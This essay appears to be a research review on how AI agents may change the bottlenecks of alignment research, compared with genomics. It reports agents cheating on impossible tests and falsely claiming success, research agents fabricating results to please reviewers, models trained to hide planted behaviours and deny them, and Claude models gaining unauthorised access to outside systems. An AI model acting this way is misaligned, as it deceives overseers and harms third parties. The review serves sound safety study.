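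Security research shows a larger gap. AI models have become good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models find. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of these flaws were on record as fixed. The true share is likely to be higher, because some of the reports were probably recent and a maintainer may fix a flaw before the ledger records it. But maintainers, many of them volunteers, still have to confirm each flaw, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else.

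## What people expect to become scarce in alignment research

Many alignment researchers expect agents to create a backlog in their field, like the backlog of unrepaired software flaws, but they disagree about which step will be the bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives one reason this is hard to predict. A shortage of one input, such as human labour, data or computing power, holds AI development back only if other inputs cannot replace it. In alignment, most of the debate is about labour, and about which human judgements agents could take over.

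### Judging results and combining them

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect the scarce step to be working out what the results mean. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their paper examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people make the next one safe. The people and agents produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys that model, which then helps assess its successor.

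Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents with no hidden goals could help produce an assessment that looks convincing but is badly wrong. They set aside the dangers that scheming agents could sabotage this work and that nobody will find a way to align the next model.

Their reason is that alignment research contains many hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has an answer that experts can verify. A fuzzy task has no clear test of success, though people may still judge it well, as when they decide whether a photograph contains a bus. On a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, people make systematic errors in judgement. The two such tasks that matter most here are deciding what a result shows about alignment and combining many results into one assessment.

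Interpreting results is hard because nobody can directly measure the alignment of a very capable model. A company cannot put the model where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Researchers have to test substitutes, such as honesty benchmarks, signals from inside the network or weaker models with planted flaws, and then judge how well these indicate the capable model's alignment. People who try to make models more capable have it easier because they can usually measure the ability they want.

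Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss more of the agents' mistakes. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that survive are the ones people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers may also have to hurry because agents produce so much work, and later systems may rely on arguments that no human can follow.

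Some evidence suggests that agents already produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. But the testers knew that the tasks were impossible, which made the misleading work easy to spot, so these figures don't measure how often reviewers would miss it.

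Most sciences recover from errors of judgement because somebody eventually discovers them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get a second attempt, because a company could deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error in its assessment.

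### Ten studies with one flaw

Combining results is hard because several studies can share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a model is dangerous and that each of ten studies has a 10% chance of missing the danger. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose that they share an assumption that fails 5% of the time, and that every study misses the danger when it fails. To keep each study's overall miss rate at 10%, a study must miss the danger about 5.3% of the time when the assumption holds. Then

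chance that all ten miss it = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

which is 500 million times higher.

The shared assumption also limits how much reassurance further studies can give. Suppose the researchers initially think there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and the studies never raise a false alarm. The table shows the remaining chance of danger after the studies find nothing.

| Studies that found nothing | Independent studies | Studies with a shared assumption |
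|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| 10 | about 1 in 40 billion | 1.2% |

If all ten studies share an assumption, the last eight barely change the result. If five of them instead relied on a different assumption that failed just as often, but independently, the remaining chance of danger would fall from 1.2% to about 0.06%.

Researchers can design studies that fail independently only if they know what the studies have in common. Copies of one model share their training, and probably some blind spots that nobody has listed. Human reviewers also share biases. New shared weaknesses can also appear suddenly. If a model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed it could not do so would fail at the same time.

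Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for these tasks, and problems with both. Developers could train agents on related tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill carries over, but they could not directly confirm that it had. Or they could use scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising work that people cannot judge unaided, such as having two AI systems debate a claim. These methods mostly split a hard question into easier ones. Some of the easier questions would still need judgement, and existing methods cannot satisfactorily combine answers that share errors. A more practical suggestion is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check.

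*Automation collapse*, an essay on the same problem, reaches a similar conclusion about the workload. Agents would save people the work of inventing methods, but if people validate those methods by testing them, safety assurance will still take people about as much work as it would for methods written by humans.

Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect agents' errors to be harder to catch than people's, but they do not compare the two. So far people have caught many of the agents' errors. Epoch AI's staff found the lucky scores behind two models' write-ups, and Anthropic's researchers found tricks they had not predicted. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody can count the errors that everyone missed. Bowkis and colleagues propose a better test, in which agents work on research projects that finished after their training data ended, so that people can check the agents' work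 against answers the agents have not seen.

Reviewing may also become more efficient. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one participant wonders whether a good interface could make many parallel agents worth running even if people trust each result less than a colleague's. A better interface would save reviewers time, but it would not reveal an assumption that all the agents shared.

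The argument as a whole resembles the claim that knowledge of what genetic variants mean stayed scarce after sequencing became cheap. The ten studies resemble protein labels that databases copied from a single experiment.

### Letting AI do the judging too

Leike (2026), who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*, though he accepts much of the problem. He calls automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task, and reports that his colleagues worked on such tasks for much of 2025 without much progress and do not really know why. He still thinks automation can go ahead, because researchers have found ways to score progress in many areas. The share of the gap recovered measures methods for weak-to-strong supervision, automated audits measure how well a finished model behaves, and automated attacks measure how well safeguards contain a model. In other areas,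 he thinks people could write a marking scheme and refine it until agents found it hard to exploit.

He expects that agents may lack research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. They could partly make up for this by trying many things, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting ones. He also sets a more modest goal than having people align a superhuman AI themselves, which is to build a system that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. People could still check its work because it would be in their own field.

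By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the research code and doing most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, alignment managers were willing to give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. That is a large benefit from software, but it suggests the managers valued most of their staff more than the tools.

Leike adds that decisions based on taste take up only a very small share of the time. If the share were 5%, then by Amdahl's law automating everything else would make research up to 20 times faster. Leike could reasonably count that as success, but those decisions would then take up nearly all the remaining time, making taste the bottleneck.

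A comment under the essay returns to the problem of shared errors. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, but copies of one model lack that variety. Research also involves many small judgements, down to which results an agent chooses to plot, so nobody can find and check them all. This weakens Leike's suggestion to repeat interesting results, because repetition removes errors due to chance but not the ones that every copy makes. An optimist could answer that most of the small judgements matter little, and that for some time people will still evaluate the important results and can correct the shared errors they notice. But this would not fix errors that nobody notices.

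*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers on the August experiment, warns that the results cover only problems that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. It cites Bowkis and colleagues for the concern that the same methods might not work for open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It adds that people have to choose benchmarks again for each model, because the old ones are too easy for more capable models.

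Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives a more general reason for optimism. Carlsmith, a philosopher, sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- **Number-go-up research.** People ask whether a clear measure improved. Much of the work on making models more capable is like this.
- **Normal science.** People ask whether a result fits a hypothesis and what new predictions follow. Biology and physics are examples, and he includes mathematics because its methods of checking are so strong.
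- **Conceptual research.** People cannot rely on experiments or proofs, so they have to think the question through. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are examples, and here he finds humanity's record of reaching agreement much weaker.

Carlsmith considers much of alignment research to be normal science. People have a good record of evaluating normal science, so he expects they can evaluate this work too. Agents could run experiments on topics such as scalable oversight, how training carries over to new tasks, and detecting scheming, and the results would help people evaluate conceptual research. Companies that want to automate other sciences will also face evaluation problems, and they have commercial reasons to solve them.

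Carlsmith sets several limits on this argument. He doubts that scalable oversight would let ordinary online workers evaluate new research in string theory, so some conceptual work may remain out of reach. A scheming AI could sabotage alignment research or withhold its best ideas, and might do so while working normally in other sciences, which would make success in those sciences less reassuring. Methods from other sciences may also come too late, after AI progress has become very fast. Finally, alignment is a young subject with few examples to learn from and few experts to give feedback, and companies may not provide enough time, computing power or staff. Carlsmith considers these practical failures extremely serious and says he has no fancy response to them.

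Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how well alignment experiments correct mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science corrects itself well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they are harder to test. If alignment experiments are more like those in psychology, calling them normal science is less reassuring than Carlsmith suggests. Carlsmith's and Leike's views are closest to the reading of the genome episode in which interpretation came from having more data, because both expect cheap experiments to improve how researchers judge experiments.

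### Choosing and formulating the questions

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, considers deciding what to test the main bottleneck. He wrote the note in March for a team that funds alignment research and does some of its own. In his view, AI automates a task quickly if the output is easy to check, the task can be specified well, feedback comes fast, training data is plentiful and the work draws on few fields. He uses these properties to sort research into four kinds.

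| Kind of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Improving fast, with no barrier likely soon |
| Formulating questions | Defining a vague danger precisely enough to test for it | About a twofold gain, and no larger jump within 18 months |
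| Judging directions | Deciding what the field should work on | Probably the last to be automated |

Deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might behave well in training only because doing so serves another goal, is a good example of the third kind. To test for it, researchers need a definition precise enough that they can be confident the test measures the right thing. Agents can propose twenty definitions in a few minutes, but Africa thinks they cannot yet judge which one captures the original worry. He expects experienced researchers with good judgement to become much more valuable as experiments become cheaper, and he advises funders to stop paying for people whose main job is to carry out experiments.

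His evidence comes mostly from his own field. In three of its five research agendas, his team says it has not yet found the right precise questions. He admits that there is little quantitative evidence, and he knows of no good benchmark for formulating questions. His team specialises in the kinds of work he expects to stay scarce, so it has direct experience of how hard that work is but may also overestimate the difficulty.

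Events since March fit his forecast but don't really test it. In both of Anthropic's 2026 studies, people chose the problem and the measure of success, so we don't know how well the agents would have chosen them. The August finding that human ideas gave agents no advantage applies only once people have fixed a question and a score, so it doesn't show how valuable choosing the question is.

Leike would answer that agents can try far more questions than a person could and keep the productive ones. As with drug screening, the gain would depend on the filter. If the agents' filter were slightly worse at recognising important questions, generating a hundred times as many could achieve little. Africa allows that taste may turn out to be a search that humans do by intuition and machines could do by brute force. He also says that a tool that quickly turned a formal definition into testable predictions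 would change his forecast. His position is closest to Mardis's warning that scarce experts would become the main expense once machines had made data cheap, although she meant experts who interpret results and he means experts who choose the questions.

### Institutions

Even a well-chosen question and a sound answer need people and organisations that can act on them. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers limit it more than intelligence does. The paper criticises AI developers' plans to solve alignment with automated research. What it calls the "big" version of these plans assumes that alignment research is limited mainly by how capable the AI systems are, so progress on safety would speed up along with the danger. Some forecasters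 conclude that most alignment work will take place in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

Six to 12 months is a short time for institutions. If alignment research grants are as slow as the biology grants Blekhman describes, a group that applied at the start of that period would still be waiting at the end. AI companies do not rely on grants and can move faster, but outside groups that might check their work often depend on grants.

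*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes some of the barriers inside the research community. AI researchers usually aim to improve average scores, share materials selectively, seldom verify one another's work and get little credit for negative results. Alignment research needs nearly the opposite, because rare failures matter most. A training method that prevents bad behaviour in 99.9% of conversations has an excellent average but still fails in a thousand of every million. Finding those failures takes several teams trying to break the method, and few researchers have an incentive to do this.

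Independent teams are also the obvious remedy for shared errors because they are more likely to rely on different assumptions, but they need access to the models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. One professor thought that when AI systems could run whole research projects, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people from the process. The interviewers had invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than most, so the numbers are at best a rough guide to opinion.

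There are two good replies to the institutional argument. First, capability still matters, since better institutions would not have enabled the models that fell short in Epoch AI's experiment to succeed. Second, AI could relieve part of the shortage. Researchers seldom replicate one another's work partly because it takes months and earns little credit, and agents could repeat many studies in days. But people would still have to decide which studies to repeat, and companies would still have to release enough material for others to repeat them. The backlog of software flaws suggests that this kind of limit is real. Good alignment research could also go unused if nobody had the job of acting on it, just as genetic tests go unused when doctors never order them. The institutional argument therefore resembles the argument that medicine was limited by something other than sequencing.

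### Computing power for large experiments

Agents also need processors to run their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this need among the strongest objections to the idea that AI could improve itself very quickly. If better methods depend on large experiments, beyond some point adding more researchers would not speed up progress, however capable they were.

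Economists describe the problem with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this standard formula:

effective research = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*K* is the computing power for research, *L* is the labour of people and AI agents, γ sets the weight of computing power, and σ is the elasticity. The table shows the effect of adding labour while computing power stays the same, starting from *K* = *L* = 1 with the two inputs weighted equally.

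| Elasticity σ | Research with 10 times the labour | Research with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times as much | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

When the elasticity σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and with equal weights even unlimited labour can only double research output. When σ is greater than 1, extra labour can increase output without limit.

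Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company should use more computing per employee, and the shift should be larger if it can easily replace one with the other. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes computing power and labour good substitutes. In a second model, progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Computing became much cheaper over the period, but the largest models grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The theory does not allow negative values, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at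 all.

The data are too weak to settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect fixes the number of large experiments, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong.

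Whether computing power becomes scarce depends mainly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. A company with a third as much computing power for research as for training cannot run even one full-size experiment. If experiments a thousandth of the size give reliable answers, it can run about 333. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also identifies plausible ways around a shortage of computing power, though it predicts that the shortage would slow progress. Better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully and so need fewer.

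These estimates concern AI research in general, and alignment research may need less computing power. Agents in Anthropic's August study tested their ideas cheaply on small models, and Africa reports that Anthropic favours running ten experiments on weak models over one expensive experiment on a large model. But if alignment methods often fail to carry over to larger models, as one of the April methods did on Claude Sonnet 4, researchers will need many large experiments and will have to compete for processors with colleagues building more capable models. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed guessed that $100,000 of computing could do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that is right, companies have a strong reason to use their computing power for whatever they value most.

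The worry resembles warnings from around 2010 that computing would hold genomics back. That shortage passed once sequencing costs stopped falling so fast and the software improved.

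## Where the genome comparison holds and where it fails

Each interpretation of how cheap sequencing affected genetics has a counterpart among the forecasts for alignment research, but the genome history supports a forecast only if the two fields are alike in the ways that mattered. Published comparisons offer little help. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review presents the Human Genome Project as an example of the international cooperation that AI needs. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Sequoia Capital's interview with Eric Ho of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, includes a passage on the analogy with the Project. Nobody seems to have asked in print whether cheap experiments will do to alignment research what cheap sequencing did to genetics, so the six comparisons below are inferences from two separate literatures.

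### Scoring against a known answer

Genome in a Bottle gave laboratories known variants to score their programs against. People who audit AI models seldom have anything similar. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that when a model misbehaves naturally, the right answer is often unknown and other factors are hard to control. Researchers therefore train a model to misbehave in a particular way, then test whether an auditor who has not been told about the flaw can find it.

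*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models, all made from one open model with 70 billion parameters. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with conversations that showed it and in others with invented documents that described it. They then trained each model, by one of two methods, not to admit to the behaviour when asked. The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned the model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged any of the guesses correct.

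| Auditor's tools | Models audited | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | All | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best extra tool | All | 58.0% |
| Average across tools | Easiest group (planted with documents) | 51.3% |
| Average across tools | Hardest group (planted with conversations) | 22.2% |

The best tool used a second model to write many openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that read the network's internal activity helped on some models, but none did as well overall. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

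The best variant-calling programs scored above 99% in 2020, and auditing is still far below that. The success rate on planted flaws also measures only a kind of recall. Precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, is much harder to measure because the original model had unlisted quirks of its own, so a guess that misses the planted flaw may still describe a real one. Genome in a Bottle avoids this problem by specifying the positions where the person has no variant, but nobody can certify that a model has no other flaws.

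How a flaw got into a model also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then looked for the habits with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. The oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had picked it up by imitating another model's answers. They identified it 10.8% of the time when the habit had been mixed into the model's ordinary training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise.

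Different methods also worked best for finding different habits. Most of the strongest results came from comparing the model with a version that lacked the habit, much as geneticists compare a genome with the reference. Szablewski and colleagues note that many real models have no natural counterpart to compare against.

Planting can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, checked 80 published models with planted decision rules and found that their general chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. A different training method repaired much of the damage. Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of Szablewski's models with a tool that translates internal activity into likely next words. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Szablewski's study suggests that planted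 flaws are easier to find than natural ones, but Wang's suggests that planting can make flaws harder to find when it damages the model, at least with some tools.

Planted flaws are perhaps closer to the simulated reads that programmers used before Genome in a Bottle, because they include only flaws that researchers have thought of. A natural flaw that several independent methods had confirmed would be a better match for a truth set. Researchers could keep a few of these secret and see whether the tools that do best on planted flaws also do best on the secret ones. If they do, automated auditing could improve as variant calling did. Otherwise, cheap experiments would mainly produce tools that are good at finding planted flaws.

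### Pooling results

ExAC could pool exomes from unrelated studies because they all shared one reference genome. Alignment experiments differ in their models, prompts and measures, and even results with the same name may not be comparable. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on the same test of general knowledge, with the two groups using different testing software.

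Batzner and colleagues offer a shared format for AI test results and a public database for them. Each record lists who ran the test, which model and settings they used, and how to read the score. Contributors can attach the individual questions and answers. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, and it now covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, gathered from 31 older formats. The database is not specific to alignment, and it is strongest on text-based tests of single models.

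A common format cannot restore information that nobody recorded. The service that ran the model is unknown or missing for 98% of the results. Averaged across the formats, only 23% of results include the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts.

Batzner and colleagues also reran 14 tests on three models and compared the answers with the official records. On one test, the official run and the rerun used different questions despite following the same procedure. On another, the official record for one model contained only blank answers, which had scored zero. The researchers could trace these faults because they had the individual answers as well as the averages, just as ExAC could reprocess old exomes because it had the reads.

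Even with perfect records, alignment results would be harder to reuse than genome data. A genetic variant is the same in everyone who carries it, and a count of how often it occurs made in 2016 is still informative today. A measurement of sycophancy describes one model under one set of prompts, and companies replace their models often. Pooled results will help researchers interpret new ones only if some patterns hold from model to model. Researchers could test this by using older models' results to predict a new model's score on a safety test before anyone runs it on that model. If the predictions are more accurate than a simple guess, such as the previous model's score, running more experiments could make results easier to interpret, as sequencing more genomes did. Otherwise, researchers would have to start almost from scratch with each model.

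### Whether mistakes come to light

A laboratory that misclassifies a variant may harm a patient, but as more patients are tested and population data accumulate, someone may eventually notice the error. Most of the suspiciously common variants that the ExAC team re-examined turned out to be harmless. Such corrections often take years, but they help later families.

Researchers can find common kinds of misbehaviour in AI models in a similar way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares forecasts made from a sample of real traffic with what models did after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time in a comparison with an older method. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Researchers can check these forecasts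 against real use, so they do not have to plant misbehaviour for the method to find.

Rare failures are harder to catch this way. If each conversation has an independent chance *p* of going wrong, then

chance of seeing no failure in *n* conversations = (1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*)

If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, researchers need to sample about 3/*p* conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would take about 30 million to find, and a single instance might be the disaster the test was meant to prevent. A model that misbehaves only when it has a real opportunity to do harm might never misbehave in the sample.

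Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways, but they worry about more capable models. The comparison with genomics is therefore fairly good for now, but present experience may be of little help in predicting when it will stop being good.

Mistakes can go unnoticed for months even when the evidence is already on file. Anthropic has examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It found three after an AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which the models might have had internet access. The search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. These revealed a fourth incident, from January.

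If companies find their most serious incidents through planned checks, and find them faster each year, alignment researchers may be able to correct their mistakes as geneticists do. If companies keep finding these incidents by chance, a judgement that a much more capable model is safe has to be right the first time.

### Work produced to please a judge

Sequencing machines make mistakes, some of them systematic, but they don't learn which of their reads the laboratory accepted. AI agents trained on approval learn roughly what reviewers accept, and this is one reason Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss more of the agents' errors.

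Research agents make many errors. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reviews earlier studies of these agents, one of which found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases it inspected. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* examined 117 papers by agents and concluded that none would be accepted at a leading venue once reviewers checked the underlying work. The papers looked much better to reviewers who read only the text. Problems such as results that did not match the agent's own files affected about 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex and 77% of those by Kimi Code, so the frequency of these problems probably depends heavily on an agent's design and training.

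Errors alone do not show that agents are pleasing a judge, since careless work would also contain many. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) provides more direct evidence. AI models rewrote 60 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, and AI reviewers scored the new versions 0.45 points higher on average, although the experiments were the same. The rewriting had mostly added interpretations that the findings did not support. So style can win approval from AI reviewers, and training an agent on their approval would reward that style.

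The best evidence on the other side comes from two research projects by Kirgis and colleagues. Seven of eleven people who made predictions beforehand expected the agent to select or manipulate its results. Instead, the agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative findings. Assisting agents misreported results five times, but the lead agent caught every case before the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues had told it to double-check that work, which suggests instructions can counteract some of the pressure. Two projects are too few to show how often they do.

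The direction of the errors could help separate carelessness from a bias towards approval. Suppose reviewers find 20 misreported numbers in a set of papers. If slips were equally likely to improve or spoil a result, the chance that 15 or more would be improvements is only about 2%. A strong lean towards better results would not prove that approval had shaped the agent, since an agent that rechecks only disappointing numbers, as human researchers sometimes do, would produce the same pattern. But it would show that the errors do not cancel out, so repeating the work would not remove them.

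Chen and colleagues used a safeguard that does not rely on repetition. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results, and the system then locked the text. A monitoring model checked that the code matched the description. This resembles registering a medical trial in advance. It prevents an agent from inventing a justification after seeing a result, but not from choosing a method that looks good for the wrong reasons.

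### Automated judging

Cheap sequencing transformed one step in genomics but left most of the judging to people. Blekhman's *Seven points on the current state of AI in genomics* points out that models can now score every variant in the genome within hours, but checking those predictions is still slow. AI research agents could in principle do every step, including the judging. Amdahl's law describes a bottleneck that arises when some part of the work stays as slow as before. If agents made every step ten times cheaper, the whole project would become ten times cheaper and its accounts would show no bottleneck, but that would not tell us whether the results were trustworthy.

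Anthropic concluded from its April study of weak-to-strong supervision that evaluation, meaning setting up experiments well enough to trust their results, could become the main bottleneck. It also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to evaluate fuzzier research, whereas nobody in genomics expected the sequencing machines to learn to interpret variants.

AI judges have so far shown useful abilities and serious weaknesses. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had five AI models look for mistakes in benchmarks. In one case, all five noticed that an answer key left out two samples without any notice to test-takers, which the human experts had missed. In another, the experts added a formatting rule that the question arguably didn't need, and the AI was more restrained.

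*AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) gives a less favourable example, partly from genomics. An AI system helped repeat published computations and could calculate all the measures, but it could not tell whether a 15% difference from the original came from different hardware or meant that the attempt had failed. In the genomics case, it also chose unsuitable statistical tests until a biologist corrected it. The AI saved much mechanical work, but without the biologist several of its errors would probably have passed as valid.

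The choice of judge is another problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that the reviewing model usually belongs to the same family as the model that did the work. It also cites audits in which AI reviewers inflated the scores of AI-written papers, rewarded overconfident claims and marked papers down for disclosing risks. Penalizing disclosure would be especially harmful in alignment research, where a disclosed risk may be the most useful part of a paper.

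*Beyond fabrication* reports no known study that has compared, claim by claim, AI verdicts on research integrity with the judgements of people who had not seen those verdicts. Such a study could be small. If experts check 300 randomly chosen claims that an AI judge has approved and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the approved claims contain errors of the kind they would notice. Repeating the check with a judge from a different model family would show how many errors depend on the choice of judge. A good result would support giving AI more of the judging. Otherwise, alignment research would be left where genomics was in the 2010s, with cheap results and too few people to interpret them.

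### Time to adapt

Genomics needed a long time to adjust and had it, including a period when sequencing costs stopped falling. In *After the gold rush*, Hall (2013) told geneticists to stop promising a future of cheap genomes and funders to expect more expensive experiments. He thought new ideas would become more valuable as a result. Costs fell again in 2015, but several of the field's main tools for checking and interpreting data appeared during the pause or soon afterwards.

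| Development | Genomics | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap data or experiments | 2008 | 2026 |
| Large public test with known answers | 2014 | February 2026, with planted flaws |
| Common rules for classifying results | 2015 | No clear equivalent |
| Large pooled collection | 2016 | June 2026, for AI tests in general |

Alignment research has two of these tools much sooner than genomics did, though in cruder forms, partly because agents are cheap. Sheshadri and colleagues ran more than 11,000 audits, 16 for each combination of 56 models and 13 sets of tools. Human teams could not have run that many, and people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the test. If agents can help build tools for checking research as fast as they produce research that needs checking, a shorter period may be enough.

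Chen and colleagues, whose training runs took about half an hour, warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, so researchers would need many long runs to see them reliably. Alignment research could then lag behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. It would be useful to track how long a typical alignment experiment takes with each generation of models. If that time grows while new models keep arriving at the same rate, researchers will complete fewer rounds of experiments on each model.

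Geneticists could also leave some questions open. A laboratory that does not know what a variant means can call it uncertain and wait for more evidence, even if that is hard on the patient. A company with an inconclusive safety assessment still has to decide whether to release the model. It can wait too, but that costs money, and competitors may go ahead. The time available for alignment research will therefore depend partly on whether companies treat an uncertain result as a reason to hold a model back.
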